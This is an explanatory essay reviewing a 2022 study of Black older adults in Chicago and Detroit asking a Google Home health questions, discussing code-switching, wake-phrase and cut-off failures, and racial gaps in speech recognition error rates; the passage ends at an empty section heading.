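# Black Older Adults, Voice Assistants and Code-Switching: Christina N. Harrington's 2022 Study of Health Information Seeking

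## The study and how it was done

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests. Most people use one on a phone or a smart speaker, such as the Google Home or the Amazon Echo. Researchers who study ageing became interested in these devices because older people can ask them about a medicine or a blood pressure reading without typing or finding the right website. Few had studied how the devices served older Black people in poorer neighbourhoods.

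Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, studied which health questions 30 Black older adults in Chicago and Detroit would feel comfortable asking an online resource, how they would word them, and what they thought of using a voice assistant to ask them. When participants tried a Google Home, it often failed to respond, cut them off or did not understand them, and many felt they had to change how they spoke to get an answer. A 71-year-old woman compared this to something she did constantly around other people: "it's kind of like a code-switching". The paper won a Best Paper award at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, according to Harris (2022) in a Carnegie Mellon University news release, *Inclusive design and research methods will lead to more innovative, intelligent technology*.

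Christina N. Harrington, the first author, is a designer and qualitative researcher with a background in electrical engineering and industrial design. She was an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon when the paper appeared. The research institute Data & Society then gave her a fellowship for 2022–23 to study how older African Americans use voice technologies. Its page on her also lists her as a visiting faculty researcher at Google, which makes the device her participants struggled with. Google Research has a profile of her, *Christina N. Harrington*, that includes work from as late as 2025.

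### African American English and code-switching

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Harrington and colleagues call it African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Scholars argued for some time over whether it was a dialect or just a passing slang among young people. Linguists such as John Rickford and Geoffrey Pullum answered by pointing to its systematic rules of grammar and pronunciation. In AAE, for instance, "she be working" means that she works regularly, and it would be a mistake to use it to mean that she is working right now. Standard American English is the variety that schools, workplaces and the media in the United States treat as correct.

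In linguistics, code-switching means alternating between languages or language varieties according to the situation. Darin Johnson, who studies code-switching among people with marginalised identities, uses the term more broadly in the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Code Switching?*, describing it as adapting how one communicates to contexts such as work, school or home. Harrington and colleagues use the narrower term cultural code-switching for changing one's speech, expression and behaviour to fit a setting where another group's norms determine what is appropriate. They draw on research about Black professionals, including work by the sociologist Adia Harvey Wingfield, who links the felt need to switch at work to social survival and countering stereotypes.

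The definition of code-switching covers tone of voice and manner as well as grammar, so a participant could say she code-switched with a smart speaker without ever having used or avoided a feature of AAE. The term is therefore good for describing an experience but poorly suited to diagnosing a fault in speech recognition.

Code-switching is also a contested term. April Baker-Bell, a scholar of language and literacy education at Michigan State University, objects to the way schools teach it. Some teachers defend the practice as respecting Black students' own language while adding "academic" English. Baker-Bell (2020) replies that any approach that fails to ask why students of colour must switch in the first place "perpetuates linguistic racism". She calls the English that students are taught to switch to White Mainstream English, and in a 2021 talk she called "Standard English" a myth that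 normalises white ways of speaking (Bankhead, 2021). The book review *Countering anti-Black linguistic racism through critical awareness, agency, and solidarity* compares her position with earlier approaches. Teachers once tried to eliminate Black English as deficient. Later teachers encouraged code-switching so that students could avoid profiling and gain opportunities. Baker-Bell wants to undo the racial ranking that makes switching advantageous.

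Harrington and colleagues apply Baker-Bell's objection to technology in a milder form. They credit her with the idea that attention to code-switching may validate the dialect, but she attributes that view to other scholars and teachers and then argues against it. Her argument still changes the question a usability researcher would normally ask, from how a person can learn to phrase requests so that the device works to why it works for one way of speaking and not another.

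### From spoken question to answer

A smart speaker processes a question in several steps, each relying on the one before. The device compares incoming sound with a stored wake phrase, here "Hey Google" or "Okay Google", and does nothing until it finds a match. It then has to detect when the person has finished speaking, which engineers call endpointing, and it can mistake a pause in mid-sentence for the end. Speech recognition turns the recorded sound into text. Other software identifies the type of request and its subject, and the assistant finds or composes an answer and reads it aloud. Alghamdi, Halvey and Nicol (2024), in *System and User Strategies to Repair Conversational Breakdowns of Spoken Dialogue Systems*, distinguish misunderstandings, in which a system gets the input wrong, from non-understandings, in which it fails to interpret the input at all, but neither label identifies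 which step failed. The person hears only the outcome, so an apology from the device may follow a garbled transcript or a perfect transcript of a question it could not answer. Dialect could plausibly matter at several steps. Pronunciation could affect wake-phrase detection and speech recognition, rhythm could affect endpointing, and grammar and vocabulary could affect interpretation.

### Diary, interviews and trials

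The fieldwork ran from early March 2020 to January 2021, during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Harrington and colleagues had planned to hold the sessions in community centres but had to move much of the work to Zoom.

At an introductory session, the researchers showed participants simple mock-ups of places where one might look for health information: Google's search page, a health website such as WebMD, a local hospital's website, a stand-alone voice assistant such as the Google Home, and a mobile one such as Siri. Participants then kept a paper diary for five days. Each day's page had a picture of a website or device, a short description of it, and a prompt to list the health questions they would ask it. The diary was meant to capture questions as they came up in daily life, not only when a researcher was present. Harris describes these as diaries about the participants' "new"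 Google Homes, but the researchers report that participants first tried the physical device in the last phase of the study.

The researchers then interviewed the participants, some in groups and some individually. They went through the diaries with participants before giving them scenarios based on the diary questions. For each scenario, participants wrote on sticky notes how they would search for the information, stuck each note on the mock-up of the resource they preferred, and then briefly discussed their choice.

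In the last phase each participant worked one-on-one with a researcher and an actual Google Home. A printed handout explained how to wake the device and give it commands. Participants tried a few requests of their own choosing, partly for practice and partly so that the researcher could confirm that the device picked up their voice. Then they went through four scenarios, asking whatever questions they thought would get them the information:

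- a new medication that the doctor had mentioned
- symptoms of high blood pressure
- diabetes, and how to change one's diet
- any other area of personal health

Afterwards the researcher asked participants whether they trusted the answers, found them credible or would want to check them elsewhere, and how easy or hard it had been to ask their questions. The session ended with co-design, in which participants described the features of an ideal device.

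These scenarios influenced the results. The four health topics that participants raised most often were managing a chronic illness, medication, recognising a chronic illness, and diet, which are nearly the same topics the researchers had told them to ask about. The topics were not arbitrary, since the scenarios were based on the diaries, but the tally is a weak guide to what the same people would ask unprompted.

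After each trial, the team saved the Google Home's log of queries and checked it against the recording of the session. This check is the strongest part of the method because it doesn't depend on the participant's own explanation of what went wrong. If the log holds only the first half of a long question, for example, the device cut the participant off. The researchers also noted each participant's attempts at repair, their term for anything a speaker does after a breakdown to be understood, such as repeating the request, speaking louder, over-articulating or choosing other words.

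Harrington and colleagues began sorting the repairs with a taxonomy that Erin Beneteau and colleagues had published in 2019. Beneteau, a speech-language pathologist, describes the underlying study in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Alexa, Let’s Work on Your Communication Skills*. Ten families with children used an Amazon Echo Dot at home for the first time, and all ten experienced breakdowns, in which the device misunderstood someone and responded inappropriately or not at all. She also found that a vague reply such as "I'm not sure" did not help families work out what had gone wrong, whereas a wrong action gave them some indication. Categories from households with small children might not fit people in their seventies, so Harrington and colleagues added new ones when a repair did not match. They do not report a figure for agreement between independent coders.

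The study produced a small body of evidence, fewer than 400 queries in all. Participants made 12 to 13 queries each on average, with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 31. For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), researchers placed 15 smart speakers with older adults for four weeks at a time, matched audio recordings to the Alexa logs and obtained 2,552 pairs of query and response. A month of home use also shows which difficulties fade with practice, which a single supervised trial cannot do. For most of the participants in Chicago and Detroit, the trial was the first time they had spoken to such a device.

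### The participants

Harrington and colleagues recruited 34 people, 13 in Chicago and 21 in Detroit. They found participants through staff at community centres and residential facilities, flyers, a mailing list of Black elders and word of mouth. In Detroit, the Community Advisory Board of the Healthier Black Elders Center, whose members were Black older adults, approved the project beforehand. Four people dropped out because of Wi-Fi problems or ill health, leaving 30 for the analysis, 25 women and 5 men.

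People aged 50 to 89 could join, but the participants listed in the paper's table were 60 to 84. (An earlier abstract, *I Wouldn't Search That With My Mobile Phone* (Harrington and Woodward, 2021), reports 34 participants aged 65 to 83 in the same two cities, apparently from the same project.) Seventeen of the 30 participants in the 2022 study had never used a stand-alone voice assistant, and three of those were not sure what one was. Six others used one frequently.

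Seventeen also held a bachelor's or master's degree, and only four had no college education, including three with vocational training. The authors name this skew towards educated people as a possible limitation. It matters more than usual because participants had to live in certain low-income areas, and the paper's table gives no personal incomes. It is hard to say in which direction the skew affects the results. Graduates have probably had more practice in Standard American English, so the device may have worked better for them than it would have for their neighbours. They may also have had more occasion to code-switch at work and been readier to call it that.

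Nineteen people took part remotely, which required a computer capable of video calls. The other 11 reported having no computer. Harrington and colleagues concede that the move to Zoom excluded people without internet access, who were among those the project was meant to reach.

### What the design leaves open

The study had no comparison group, such as white participants of the same age and inexperience working through the same scenarios, so it cannot show how many of the failures any beginner would have had. Harrington and colleagues write that cultural background was "more at play" in many of the breakdowns than unfamiliarity with the device, but they could not test this with their design.

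Harrington's team also did not measure how much AAE each participant spoke, either in general or to the Google Home, though such measurement is feasible. At the University of Kansas, Adams, Otluck and Kemper, in *Code-Switching by Young and Older African American Adults*, had two interviewers ask each person similar background questions, one in standard English and the other in Black English Vernacular, an older name for AAE. They then compared the grammar, length and dialect of the replies. Similar data from Chicago and Detroit could show whether the heaviest users of AAE had the most trouble.

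The team also did not report a recognition error rate. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. The team had both recordings and logs, so they could have calculated it for every request that woke the device. They say that "many" of the 30 participants spoke of code-switching, but do not give a number.

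Harrington and colleagues do not explain in the main text how a remote participant's voice reached the Google Home. If the device sat beside the researcher and the voice came out of a laptop, then compression, dropped syllables and lag on the video call could have caused errors unrelated to dialect. The practice requests would have exposed a dead connection, but not a slightly degraded one. Of the 30 participants, 19 were from Detroit and 11 from Chicago. Since 19 also took part remotely and 11 had no computer, the remote group was probably the Detroit group. The researchers saw no difference between the cities in their themes, which is some indirect reassurance, but themes are coarse, and a modest rise in errors in one group could easily have escaped notice.

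Harrington and colleagues are unusually open about their own backgrounds. A Black researcher from the South, who has a doctorate, collected the data. A graduate student from the Midwest, of mixed Puerto Rican and Black descent, coded it. Two women, one white and raised in the South and the other an immigrant from urban India, continued the analysis. Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that the theme of code-switching might not have emerged if the interviewers had not shared the participants' cultural identity. Participants seemed to treat code-switching as something the researcher would already understand.

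That is a fair argument for the choice of team, since people may well keep such remarks from a stranger who would need them explained. It also means that the central finding depends partly on who asked the questions. The follow-up questions listed in the paper cover trust, credibility and ease but not dialect, which suggests that participants raised the subject themselves. However, some of the quoted remarks read like answers to a direct question about it.

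## Where spoken health questions failed

Each participant typically made about a dozen requests to the Google Home, including some for music, the weather or small talk. Harrington and colleagues sorted the 200 health questions, a little over half of all requests, into nine categories.

| What the person wanted | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Managing an existing chronic condition | "What precautions can I take to lower my blood pressure?" | 39 |
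| Medicines: side effects, doses and interactions | "Could you help me about a medication Lasix?" | 39 |
| Recognising or learning about a chronic illness | "Could you tell me more about bronchitis?" | 35 |
| Food and diet | "How much sugar do I need?" | 30 |
| Vital signs and their acceptable ranges | "What number is safe for a pre-diabetic?" | 19 |
| COVID-19 or vaccines | The number of people infected | 15 |
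| General health and fitness | What to do about a stubbed toe | 13 |
| Preventing illness | How to avoid catching the flu | 5 |
| Home remedies | Whether it is safe to drink eucalyptus oil | 5 |

Most of these examples are short and would work as typed searches, but spoken questions could be longer. P38 (Harrington and colleagues identify participants by number) asked in one turn what the normal blood pressure range is, how to lower blood pressure and which foods help.

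A voice assistant can fail to answer a health question because it misunderstands the speaker. Kai Tiaki's *'Siri, should I take this pill?'* describes a test in which assistants generally answered medicine questions accurately once they had interpreted them. They were weaker at speech recognition and comprehension, which the article treats as a possible safety problem for older people who take several medicines.

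### The wake phrase

Twenty-eight of the 30 participants had trouble waking the device. Many said "Google" alone or went straight to their question instead of saying "Hey Google" or "Okay Google", while others tried "Hi Google" or "Hello Google". P39, who had never used a voice assistant, began 13 of 14 queries with just "Google", as in "Google, what is a healthy blood pressure".

When the assistant didn't respond, people repeated themselves, spoke louder or pronounced "Google" with exaggerated care. None of this helps when the wording is wrong. Eventually they looked up the right phrase in the handout or asked the researcher, an option they wouldn't have when alone at home.

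P39's question has no features of AAE and lacks only the word "Hey". Harrington and colleagues attribute many of these failures to habits from ordinary conversation, where people don't need a fixed phrase to begin and "Hi" works as well as "Hey".

Unfamiliarity with voice assistants explains only some of the trouble with wake phrases. Only two participants avoided the problem, so at least four of the six who frequently used a stand-alone voice assistant must have had it. One of them, P8, admitted afterwards that he had not used either phrase. Some may have been used to another brand. P29, for example, owned an Amazon Echo Dot, which wakes to "Alexa" by default. Wake phrases differ between manufacturers, and the device gives no hint when someone uses the wrong one.

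Dialect could still have mattered for anyone who said "Hey Google" correctly and got no response. Harrington and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

### Cut-offs

Once activated, the Google Home sometimes began answering before the person had finished. P1 asked, "I'm a borderline diabetic, is there any information on preventions for diabetes?" The device captured the question only up to "information" and gave a general answer about glucose intolerance.

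The device captured every word correctly but failed at endpointing, which is detecting when a speaker has finished. "Is there any information" is a complete question, so even a short pause after it could have been mistaken for the end. Lag on a video call is an unlikely cause because P1 was one of the Chicago participants, who probably took part in person. Nothing in the example points to dialect, although a speaker's rhythm can affect where pauses fall. P1 had never used a voice assistant and may not have known to keep talking without a break, but needing users to do so is a limitation of the device's design.

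Word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition, does not distinguish a lost ending from misheard words. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, count a transcript as having a cut-off ending when at least its last three words are missing. P1's question lost its last four words, which gives it a word error rate of 33% even though the device misheard nothing.

People responded to cut-offs by over-articulating and by changing the rhythm or intonation of their speech. They also felt they had to word their questions more carefully, which often made them pause and take longer. Pausing could get them cut off again, because the device treats a pause as the end of a question. P5 recommended composing the whole question beforehand, which would work better but takes away much of the convenience of speaking.

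### Questions the device could not handle

In the remaining kind of breakdown, the Google Home replied with something like "Sorry, I don't know how to help with that" and offered nothing else. Sometimes it could not do what was asked, such as recite the Lord's Prayer. In other cases the wording seems to have been the problem, and people most often responded by rephrasing the request.

P02 asked, "Hey Google, how do I find if I'm diabetic". Saying "find if" for "find out if" is a slip that any speaker might make. After that question failed, P02 asked, "what do I do if I'm diabetic", and the device listed early signs and symptoms. P02 had wanted this information from the first question, but it does not answer the second, which was about what a person with diabetes should do. The device seems to have matched the wording to a stock topic without interpreting either question.

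P06, a 71-year-old man who occasionally used voice assistants, told the device, "I use several high blood pressure medication I can't think of the name", and asked for "some names". The device could not help. When he said, "I want you to tell me the blood pressure medications on the market", it read out the names of eight drugs from the website Healthline.

Of these four cases, only P06's first attempt has a plausible trace of AAE. Some speakers of AAE leave off the plural *-s* when another word, here "several", already shows that there is more than one. The second attempt has the *-s*, but it differs in almost every other way too. It makes one direct request that names the subject, whereas "some names" makes sense only to a listener who has connected it with the previous clause. Repeating the second sentence without the *-s* would have shown whether the plural mattered. Harrington and colleagues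 do not say whether the device transcribed P02's and P06's first attempts correctly, so a recognition error remains possible in both.

### Abandoned questions and self-blame

Some people dropped the subject and asked about something else when they thought the device would not understand them. Harrington and colleagues treat this separately from rewording, in which a person still wants the same information, but they do not count how often it happened. Abandonment is easy to miss in a log of queries because the next question may get a good answer even though the earlier one, about a medicine or a symptom, was never answered.

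Participants who gave up tended to say that the device did not know the answer or, more often, that it could not understand their voice or the way they talked. P29, who used her Echo Dot a lot while cooking, said that her voice "just doesn't register clearly" with the Google Home and that even the Echo often failed to catch what she said. Although the diagnosis is her own, her complaint is better evidence of a recognition problem than P39's or P1's case, and inexperience does not explain it.

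Many others blamed themselves. P10 thought that, whether speaking or typing, a person had to "make it make sense for a computer". P30 said she needed to be more specific. P39 also resolved to ask "more specific questions", although "what is a healthy blood pressure" was specific enough and the missing "Hey" was the more obvious problem. The device's silence or generic apology gave people little information about what had gone wrong, and some of them misidentified the cause.

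### The same breakdowns among other older adults

Much of this also happens to older people in general. Brewer, Pierce and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Older Adult’s Voice Assistant Use*, surveyed 201 people aged 65 and over, then interviewed 35 older adults as they used a voice assistant in scenarios about flu, migraine and high blood pressure. People who expected the assistant to converse like a human ran into breakdowns, and they reworded their queries when the topic was complex. "Hi Google" and P06's two attempts would fit these findings.

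Trouble with the wake phrase is also common. Harrington and colleagues note that earlier studies found the same problem, including *Use of Intelligent Voice Assistants by Older Adults* (2020), for which Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater placed Echo Dots for three weeks in seven households of older people who seldom used digital technology. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026), two participants with dementia had so much difficulty saying the wake word that the researchers left them out of the accuracy analysis. The researchers suggest a button as another way to start. Speakers with dementia also talked more slowly, and the researchers recommend waiting longer before deciding that a person has finished.

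The most useful figures come from *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, a month-long study of Alexa use with 19 participants, 14 of them white and three African American. About one in four of their requests failed, for a total of 632 failures. Participants said "Alexis" instead of "Alexa" 49 times. The device caught only part of a request 29 times and interrupted once, so cut-offs made up less than 5% of the failures. The researchers had switched on a setting that gives people longer to finish speaking, so cut-offs might have been more common with the default setting.

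In 406 of the 632 failures, nearly two-thirds, Alexa captured the words accurately but then misinterpreted them, could not meet the request or did not respond. According to the study's table, 24 of 43 health questions failed. The text gives a rate of 52%, but the table lists that rate for questions about Alexa itself. Practice did not help much, as the overall error rate stayed between 20% and 30% for all four weeks.

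People often gave up there too. When the researchers grouped each failure with the attempts to fix it, they counted 346 separate problems, of which people resolved 160. One of the African American participants, a 73-year-old woman, said that having to rephrase everything was "like teaching English to non-English speakers". Some participants who did the same rephrasing blamed themselves, but she blamed the machine.

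Age, inexperience and poor design can therefore cause, on their own, every kind of breakdown that occurred in Chicago and Detroit. Dialect may still have made the breakdowns more frequent. A comparison with the mostly white group that used Alexa can't show whether it did, because the device, the tasks and the length of use were all different.

People can also keep using these devices despite the errors. The University of Michigan's *‘Alexa, set the alarm for me to take my medication’* describes residents of a long-term care community who had used Alexa for at least a year, all of them at least twice a day. They had started with training that encouraged them to explore, which is a much easier introduction than a single trial with a printed handout.

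### From Google Assistant to Gemini

Google is replacing Google Assistant, the software that failed these participants, with Gemini for Home, a voice assistant built on its large language models. It began offering Gemini for Home in October 2025. Switching is optional for now, but Google will retire Google Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027, as Schenck (2026) reports in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*. Even first-generation Google Home speakers are getting Gemini Live, a mode for longer conversations, according to Morgan (2026) in *Your old Google Home device is getting Gemini Live*. Amazon has made a similar change on the Echo with Alexa+.

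Kattukaran (2025) confirms in *Gemini for Home*, the product's announcement, that people still say "Hey Google" to begin, though they need not repeat it during a Gemini Live conversation. Since April 2026, they can also continue an ordinary exchange without it, because the microphone stays open for a few seconds after each answer. According to Google's release notes (2026), someone must first turn this on in the Google Home app's settings, which a first-time user is unlikely to find. It also would not have helped with P39's opening "Google". Android Authority (2026) reported that a June update made Gemini better at filtering out accidental activations. Stricter filtering can make a device miss more genuine attempts, unless the detection itself has improved.

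Google has worked on cut-offs directly. Its release notes list fewer premature interruptions in March 2026, and in April a method of detecting the end of a request that takes account of how fast the person is talking. This could help people who speak slowly or stop to choose their words. However, Google gives no figure for how often Gemini still cuts people off, although the same notes put numbers on its speed, such as everyday commands running up to 40% faster. (Google writes the notes with Gemini's help and warns that they may need correcting.)

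Current speech recognisers can still lose words for other reasons. Mansoor and colleagues streamed recordings to eleven of them in October and November 2026. Three left out 26–28% of whispered words, and still lost 21–26% when the researchers relaxed or switched off the feature that detects when a speaker has finished. This suggests that waiting longer will not recover every missing word. The test involved dictation, not smart speakers, and most of the English came from one reader, so it provides little evidence about older voices.

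Language models have probably helped most with questions like P02's and P06's. A current model easily handles "how do I find if I'm diabetic" and can connect "some names" with the medicines in the previous clause. Google advertises that people no longer have to memorise rigid commands and can correct themselves mid-sentence.

A little evidence comes from older users, though with a much earlier model. Halfway through the Alexa study, the researchers added a skill, Amazon's term for an add-on, that passed questions to ChatGPT-3.5. People in only four of the 15 homes tried it, for 64 turns, seven of which were health questions. About 31% of the 64 turns failed, compared with about 43% of information questions put to ordinary Alexa. The failures to recognise what someone wanted all occurred when people tried to leave the skill. Three times the device heard only part of a request, and nobody recovered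 from any of these failures. The woman who had talked about teaching English now said, "I think I wasn't thinking fast enough."

A language model can also make a failure harder to notice. If it receives half a question or a garbled one, it may answer fluently where Google Assistant would have apologised, and the person may not realise that it has answered a different question.

No published test appears to have measured how well Gemini for Home or Alexa+ works for older adults, let alone for Black older adults asking about their health. Reports from the general public are a poor substitute. Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, writes that users mostly complained about the migration, though some have recently praised Gemini, chiefly for how quickly it handles requests such as turning lights on and off.

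## Code-switching, and whether dialect caused the failures

Anyone may have to reword a question for a smart speaker. Many participants in Chicago and Detroit felt they also had to change the kind of English they spoke.

### What participants said they changed

P31, a 63-year-old woman who had used a voice assistant once, gave the fullest list of changes. She said people had to change their words and diction, avoid names from outside "the Caucasian round", and use "No ebonic" (Ebonics is another name for AAE). P11, the woman who compared these changes to code-switching, described speaking "a little more clearer than your actual conversational dialect" and perhaps choosing different words. Other participants avoided contractions. "Gonna" and "wanna" are common in all kinds of casual American speech, while Harrington and colleagues link "fixin" more closely to AAE. Some participants also described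 speaking with less inflection.

Participants complained about the effort and the loss of spontaneity. P36 said that she would have to sit down and write out her questions first, and "couldn't do it spur of the moment". P32 wanted an answer straight away and said that having to work out how to ask was "defeating my purpose". Harrington and colleagues present both remarks as burdens of code-switching, but neither participant mentions dialect in them. Any beginner might worry, as P36 did, about the "format" of a question. Switching may well add to the effort. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, cite research suggesting that when people speak two dialects, suppressing the one that doesn't suit the setting takes mental effort. The quotations from Chicago and Detroit don't show how much of the effort came from switching and how much from composing a question.

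Many participants assumed from the start that the Google Home would not understand them, and some switched to something closer to Standard English before anything had gone wrong. P39 thought that "You must speak standard English to be understood by it", then added, "I would imagine." That expectation is reasonable for someone who has had to switch around other people for decades. But if a person never used their ordinary speech with the Google Home, nobody can tell from its logs how well it would have handled that speech.

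### The authors' explanation

Harrington and colleagues attributed many of the breakdowns more to cultural background than to age or unfamiliarity, the usual explanations for older people's trouble with voice assistants. They thought age even helped, because decades of code-switching had made participants good at recognising and describing when they had to do it. They warn designers not to dismiss such accounts as signs of poor technical skill.

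The warning is fair, but it doesn't show which cause mattered most. Neither P39's missing "Hey" nor P1's cut-off question points to dialect. Cultural background is also broader than dialect. The Google Home often apologised when people asked for health information specific to Black Americans, and transcribing their questions perfectly would not have helped if the device had no such information.

The argument combines the claims that participants felt they had to switch, that they did switch, and that the device recognised their ordinary speech less well. The interviews are direct evidence that participants felt they had to switch, but the evidence that they did is partial. The recordings captured people over-articulating, raising their voices and rewording, but the researchers did not compare this with how the same people usually talked. They could have begun that comparison with the interviews,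 which they had also recorded. The study has no recognition error rates, so evidence that the device recognised participants' ordinary speech less well has to come from other sources.

### How people speak to devices

In *African American English Speakers' Pitch Variation and Rate Adjustments* (2024), Michelle Cohn and colleagues analysed 153 recordings of 19 Black adults who imagined talking to a voice assistant or to another person. They spoke more slowly to the imagined assistant and varied their pitch less. These adjustments did not depend on how often they reported recognition errors, which fits the accounts of people in Chicago and Detroit who code-switched before the device had failed.

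Slower speech is weak evidence of code-switching, however, because other speakers also slow down when talking to devices. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, cite an earlier experiment in which people lengthened their vowels after a recognition error, and point out that vowel length is not a regional dialect feature. The flatter pitch is closer to the reduced inflection Harrington's participants described. Neither change shows that a person avoided AAE grammar or vocabulary.

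Mengesha and colleagues also ran a two-week diary study with 30 Black users of voice technology, and 28 of them said they modified their speech. That figure can't show how common the habit is among Black Americans, because the researchers chose people who already believed that the way they spoke caused errors. Even these participants disagreed about the role of race. Of the 28 who answered, 15 agreed that they had to modify their speech because the technology did not understand people from their racial group, and nine disagreed, eight strongly.

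Liang and Wassink questioned a larger and more varied group of 215 people in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. All described themselves as speakers of underrepresented dialects, but not all were Black. In Atlanta, where most participants were Black, 58% said they changed the way they spoke or code-switched. The questionnaire combined the two in a single answer, so some may only have spoken more slowly. At the other three sites, where the questionnaire listed the changes separately, 71% said they slowed down, 73% spoke louder and 60% changed their words. One Gulf Coast participant said of Siri, "I put on my white voice when I use it."

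Lack of practice probably does not explain these answers, since everyone in the sample used voice technology regularly and the average age at each site was between 23 and 34. But Liang and Wassink recruited volunteers and did not question speakers of mainstream English, who might also report slowing down and rewording.

### Error rates for Black and white speakers

Comparing word error rates between groups shows whether a device recognises one group's speech less well. These rates count lost words, such as the end of P1's question, as well as misheard ones.

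The best-known comparison is *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), in which Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran recorded interviews through speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The result is relevant to Harrington's participants because they used a Google device in the same period. However, interviews are very different from short spoken commands, and the Google service Koenecke's team tested may not have been the one in the Google Home.

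Fair-Speech, a newer collection, is closer to the way people use voice assistants. Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record about 26,500 commands on their phones, such as requests for music or calls (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*). Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech recognisers on these recordings in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* Black speakers had the highest word error rate of any ethnic group in all nine.

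| Recogniser | Tested by | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Ginjala and colleagues | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Ginjala and colleagues | 11.7% | 4.9% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Ginjala and colleagues | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Whisper-small | Ginjala and colleagues | 18.6% | 10.5% |
| Whisper-small | Veliche and colleagues | 17.0% | 4.5% |
| Whisper-large-v2 | Veliche and colleagues | 9.5% | 4.0% |

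Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most accurate of the nine. At its error rates, it would make about one error on average in a twelve-word question like P1's from a Black speaker, and about one error in every three such questions from white speakers.

Several of the nine recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR, use a large language model to turn sound into text. Ginjala and colleagues found no sign that these were more unequal as a group than the others, even though such models are trained mainly on standard written English and so might "correct" AAE and widen the gap.

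The gap between Black and white speakers in Whisper-large-v3, a recogniser from OpenAI, was not statistically significant, and Ginjala and colleagues conclude that making Whisper larger narrowed it. Their figures for white speakers give reason to doubt this. Ginjala's and Veliche's teams both ran Whisper-small on Fair-Speech and got similar results for Black speakers, but Ginjala's error rate for white speakers is more than twice Veliche's. The two teams may have produced or scored the transcripts differently. Whisper also sometimes repeats a phrase over and over, and because every added word counts as an error, a few such transcripts can raise a group's average considerably. The near-equal result for Whisper-large-v3 may therefore reflect an inflated error rate for white speakers more than better recognition of Black speakers.

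Other differences between the groups could also distort the comparison. Black participants in Fair-Speech were disproportionately men, for example, and the recognisers made more errors with men. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) removed the noisiest recordings and compared speakers matched on gender, age, first language and social class. The difference between men and women disappeared, but all three recognisers they tested still did worse with Black speakers.

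This is good evidence of a racial gap in recognising spoken commands. It is weaker evidence about the people Harrington studied, because Veliche and colleagues left out the few speakers over 65, and 25 of Harrington's 30 participants were older than that.

Speech recognition can improve without closing gaps of this kind. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. The gap between standard accents and the worst-recognised accent shrank reliably in only two of the eight. Most of the accents were those of people who had learned English as a second language, so the result may not apply to AAE.

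### Accent, grammar and vocabulary

Fair-Speech records each person's race but not how much AAE they used. Many Black Americans use little or none, so a racial gap is not necessarily caused by dialect.

Veliche and colleagues, who built Fair-Speech, write that they gave people broad prompts, such as asking how they would search for a song, and let them supply their own commands, because reading aloud sounds less natural. This contradicts Ginjala and colleagues, who write that everyone read the same sentences. The error rates may therefore reflect differences in wording, including names, grammar and vocabulary, as well as accent.

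In a true reading test, everyone reads the same script, so any difference in errors has to come from the sound of the speech or the recording quality. Lai and Holliday (2023), in *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, gave speakers of AAE and of General American English a reading task and compared their error rates with seven measures of speech rhythm. The racial gap appeared there too. But a reading test leaves out much of what makes AAE a dialect, because people reading a standard script have no chance to use its grammar, such as "she be working", or its vocabulary.

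In *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Martin and Tang (2020) tested one of these features separately, the habitual "be" in "she be working". They used more than 100 hours of spoken AAE to test two recognisers, one of them Google's. Both handled habitual "be" worse than other uses of "be", according to the literature review *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022). Such errors can matter in a health question. Someone who says that her blood pressure "be high" in the morning means that it usually is, and a transcript with "is" or "was" loses that meaning.

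More recent work has concentrated on pronunciation. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) relates the errors of four commercial recognisers to eleven pronunciation features among speakers from four ethnic groups. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) examines how two recognisers represent a common feature of AAE, the loss of a consonant at the end of a word such as "test" or "cold". Koenecke's results also point to sound, because the gap in her study was just as large when Black and white speakers used identical phrases.

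If pronunciation is the main problem, some of the changes participants made would have helped little. A person can easily avoid "fixin" or a slang word, but changing one's vowels and rhythm for a whole question is much harder. The assistant may also cut off someone who manages it by pausing between words.

The most direct way to test whether dialect caused the failures is to change the recogniser and keep the speech the same. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used a dialect classifier to select recordings to further train an existing recogniser. The recogniser's error rate for AAE fell by 7.7% in relative terms, and the gap between AAE and mainstream American English shrank by 38.9%. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) also trained a recogniser further on Black speech, which narrowed but did not close a gap between Black and white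 tutors. At least part of the problem therefore lies in recognisers' training data, which speakers can't fix by choosing their words more carefully.

Ezema's study also shows how recognition errors can affect later analysis of a transcript. Software that rated the tutors' teaching gave Black tutors higher scores when it used human transcripts, but this advantage disappeared when it used the recogniser's.

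### The objection about recording quality

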